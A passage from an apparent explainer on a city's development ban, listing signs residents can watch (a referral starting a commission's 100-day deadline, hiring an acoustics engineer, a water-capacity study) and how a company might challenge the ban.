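| 21 October 2027, a year after the ban | The council has adopted the rules and lifted the ban | The city has not advertised a hearing |

The referral in the second row is the most useful sign, because it starts the commission's 100-day deadline. Before then, residents can check whether the city has hired an acoustics engineer or paid for a study of spare water capacity. Either would show that the city is working on the hardest standards, even if it has no draft to publish.

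An exemption for a single project would be a bad sign, because the council would be judging that project without standards.

Before suing, a company would probably take a less visible step, such as filing a site plan or asking the zoning administrator for a written decision that the ban doesn't apply to its land, and then appeal the refusal. An early challenge wouldn't mean the pause had failed, but a lawsuit in late 2027 would be much more serious if there were still no draft.
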